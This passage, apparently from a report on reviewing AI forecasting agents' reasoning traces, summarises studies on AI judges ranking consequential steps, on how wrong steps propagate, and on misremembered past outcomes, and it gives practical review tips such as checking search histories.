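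The researchers then asked four AI judges, with up to 32 billion parameters, to rate the importance of each step from the text. They also trained versions of the same models on the measured values. They scored each judge by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the judge ranks the consequential steps near the top. Even a perfect judge would score below 1 because the measurements are noisy, so the researchers estimated a realistic maximum by using half of the 50 continuations to predict the results from the other half.

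| | Solutions with a right answer | Solutions with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Trained judges | 0.065–0.10 | 0.28–0.30 |
| Realistic maximum | 0.51–0.64 | about 0.6 |

The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the maximum. Wrong answers may be easier to judge partly because the model often makes up its answer in the last step, so a judge can do well just by flagging that step.

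This measure of importance differs from the everyday one. A step that the model would almost always have written scores near zero, even if the answer depends on it. For example, looking up the base rate would score near zero for a forecaster that does it in every run. The judges scored low because they failed to find the turning points, which a reviewer needs to do when explaining why a forecast went wrong. They may still have followed the argument. Larger judges did better without training, so current frontier models might beat these figures.

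### Errors that readers can still find

A reader can check many statements in a trace against outside facts without knowing whether the model relied on those statements. A misread resolution rule is the simplest error to check for, because the rule is in the question. Anyone who compared turn 5 of the strike record with the rules would have seen the mistake about the start date.

Many such errors are harmless. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to map how the steps in 1,260 traces build on one another, and to mark wrong steps in the mathematics and science problems. In reasoning models, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no link to the final answer, 6.0% led to a right answer and 14.4% led to a wrong one. The models' own comments were a useful guide to which steps were correct. Steps that a model later endorsed were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 45.6%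 for those it criticised.

But the links in these maps come from the wording. Lee and colleagues measured the influence between steps by blocking attention between them. These measurements predicted the maps' links little better than connecting each step to its nearest neighbours did. An error that looks abandoned may therefore still affect the answer. Checking whether the final answer repeats the error is sensible, but it can't rule this out.

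The kind of factual error seems to matter. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked four leading models to recall how 1,300 prediction-market questions from 2023 and 2024 turned out. When a model recalled the right outcome, Claude Haiku 4.5 searched the web to check the model's short explanation. The researchers then compared each model's forecasting errors with its memory of the ten most similar past questions.

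Forecasts were worse when a model had misremembered outcomes. Its squared error was about 0.06 higher if it got three of the ten outcomes wrong than if it got only details wrong. When it remembered the outcomes correctly but got details wrong, its forecasts were about as good as when its explanations were fully correct. So a reviewer with limited time should check what the agent believes happened in similar cases before checking its dates. The link between misremembered outcomes and worse forecasts is a correlation, and it may arise because a model both remembers and forecasts badly on topics it knows little about. The paper also describes its forecast questions inconsistently, so it is unclear whether the errors are distances from outcomes or from market prices.

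Missing evidence is easiest to find in the agent's search history, which records what the agent did, regardless of how it explains itself. The 17 queries in the first Brazilian run show that the agent never searched for COP30. A reviewer who spots such a gap can run the search, give the agent the results and ask for a new forecast.
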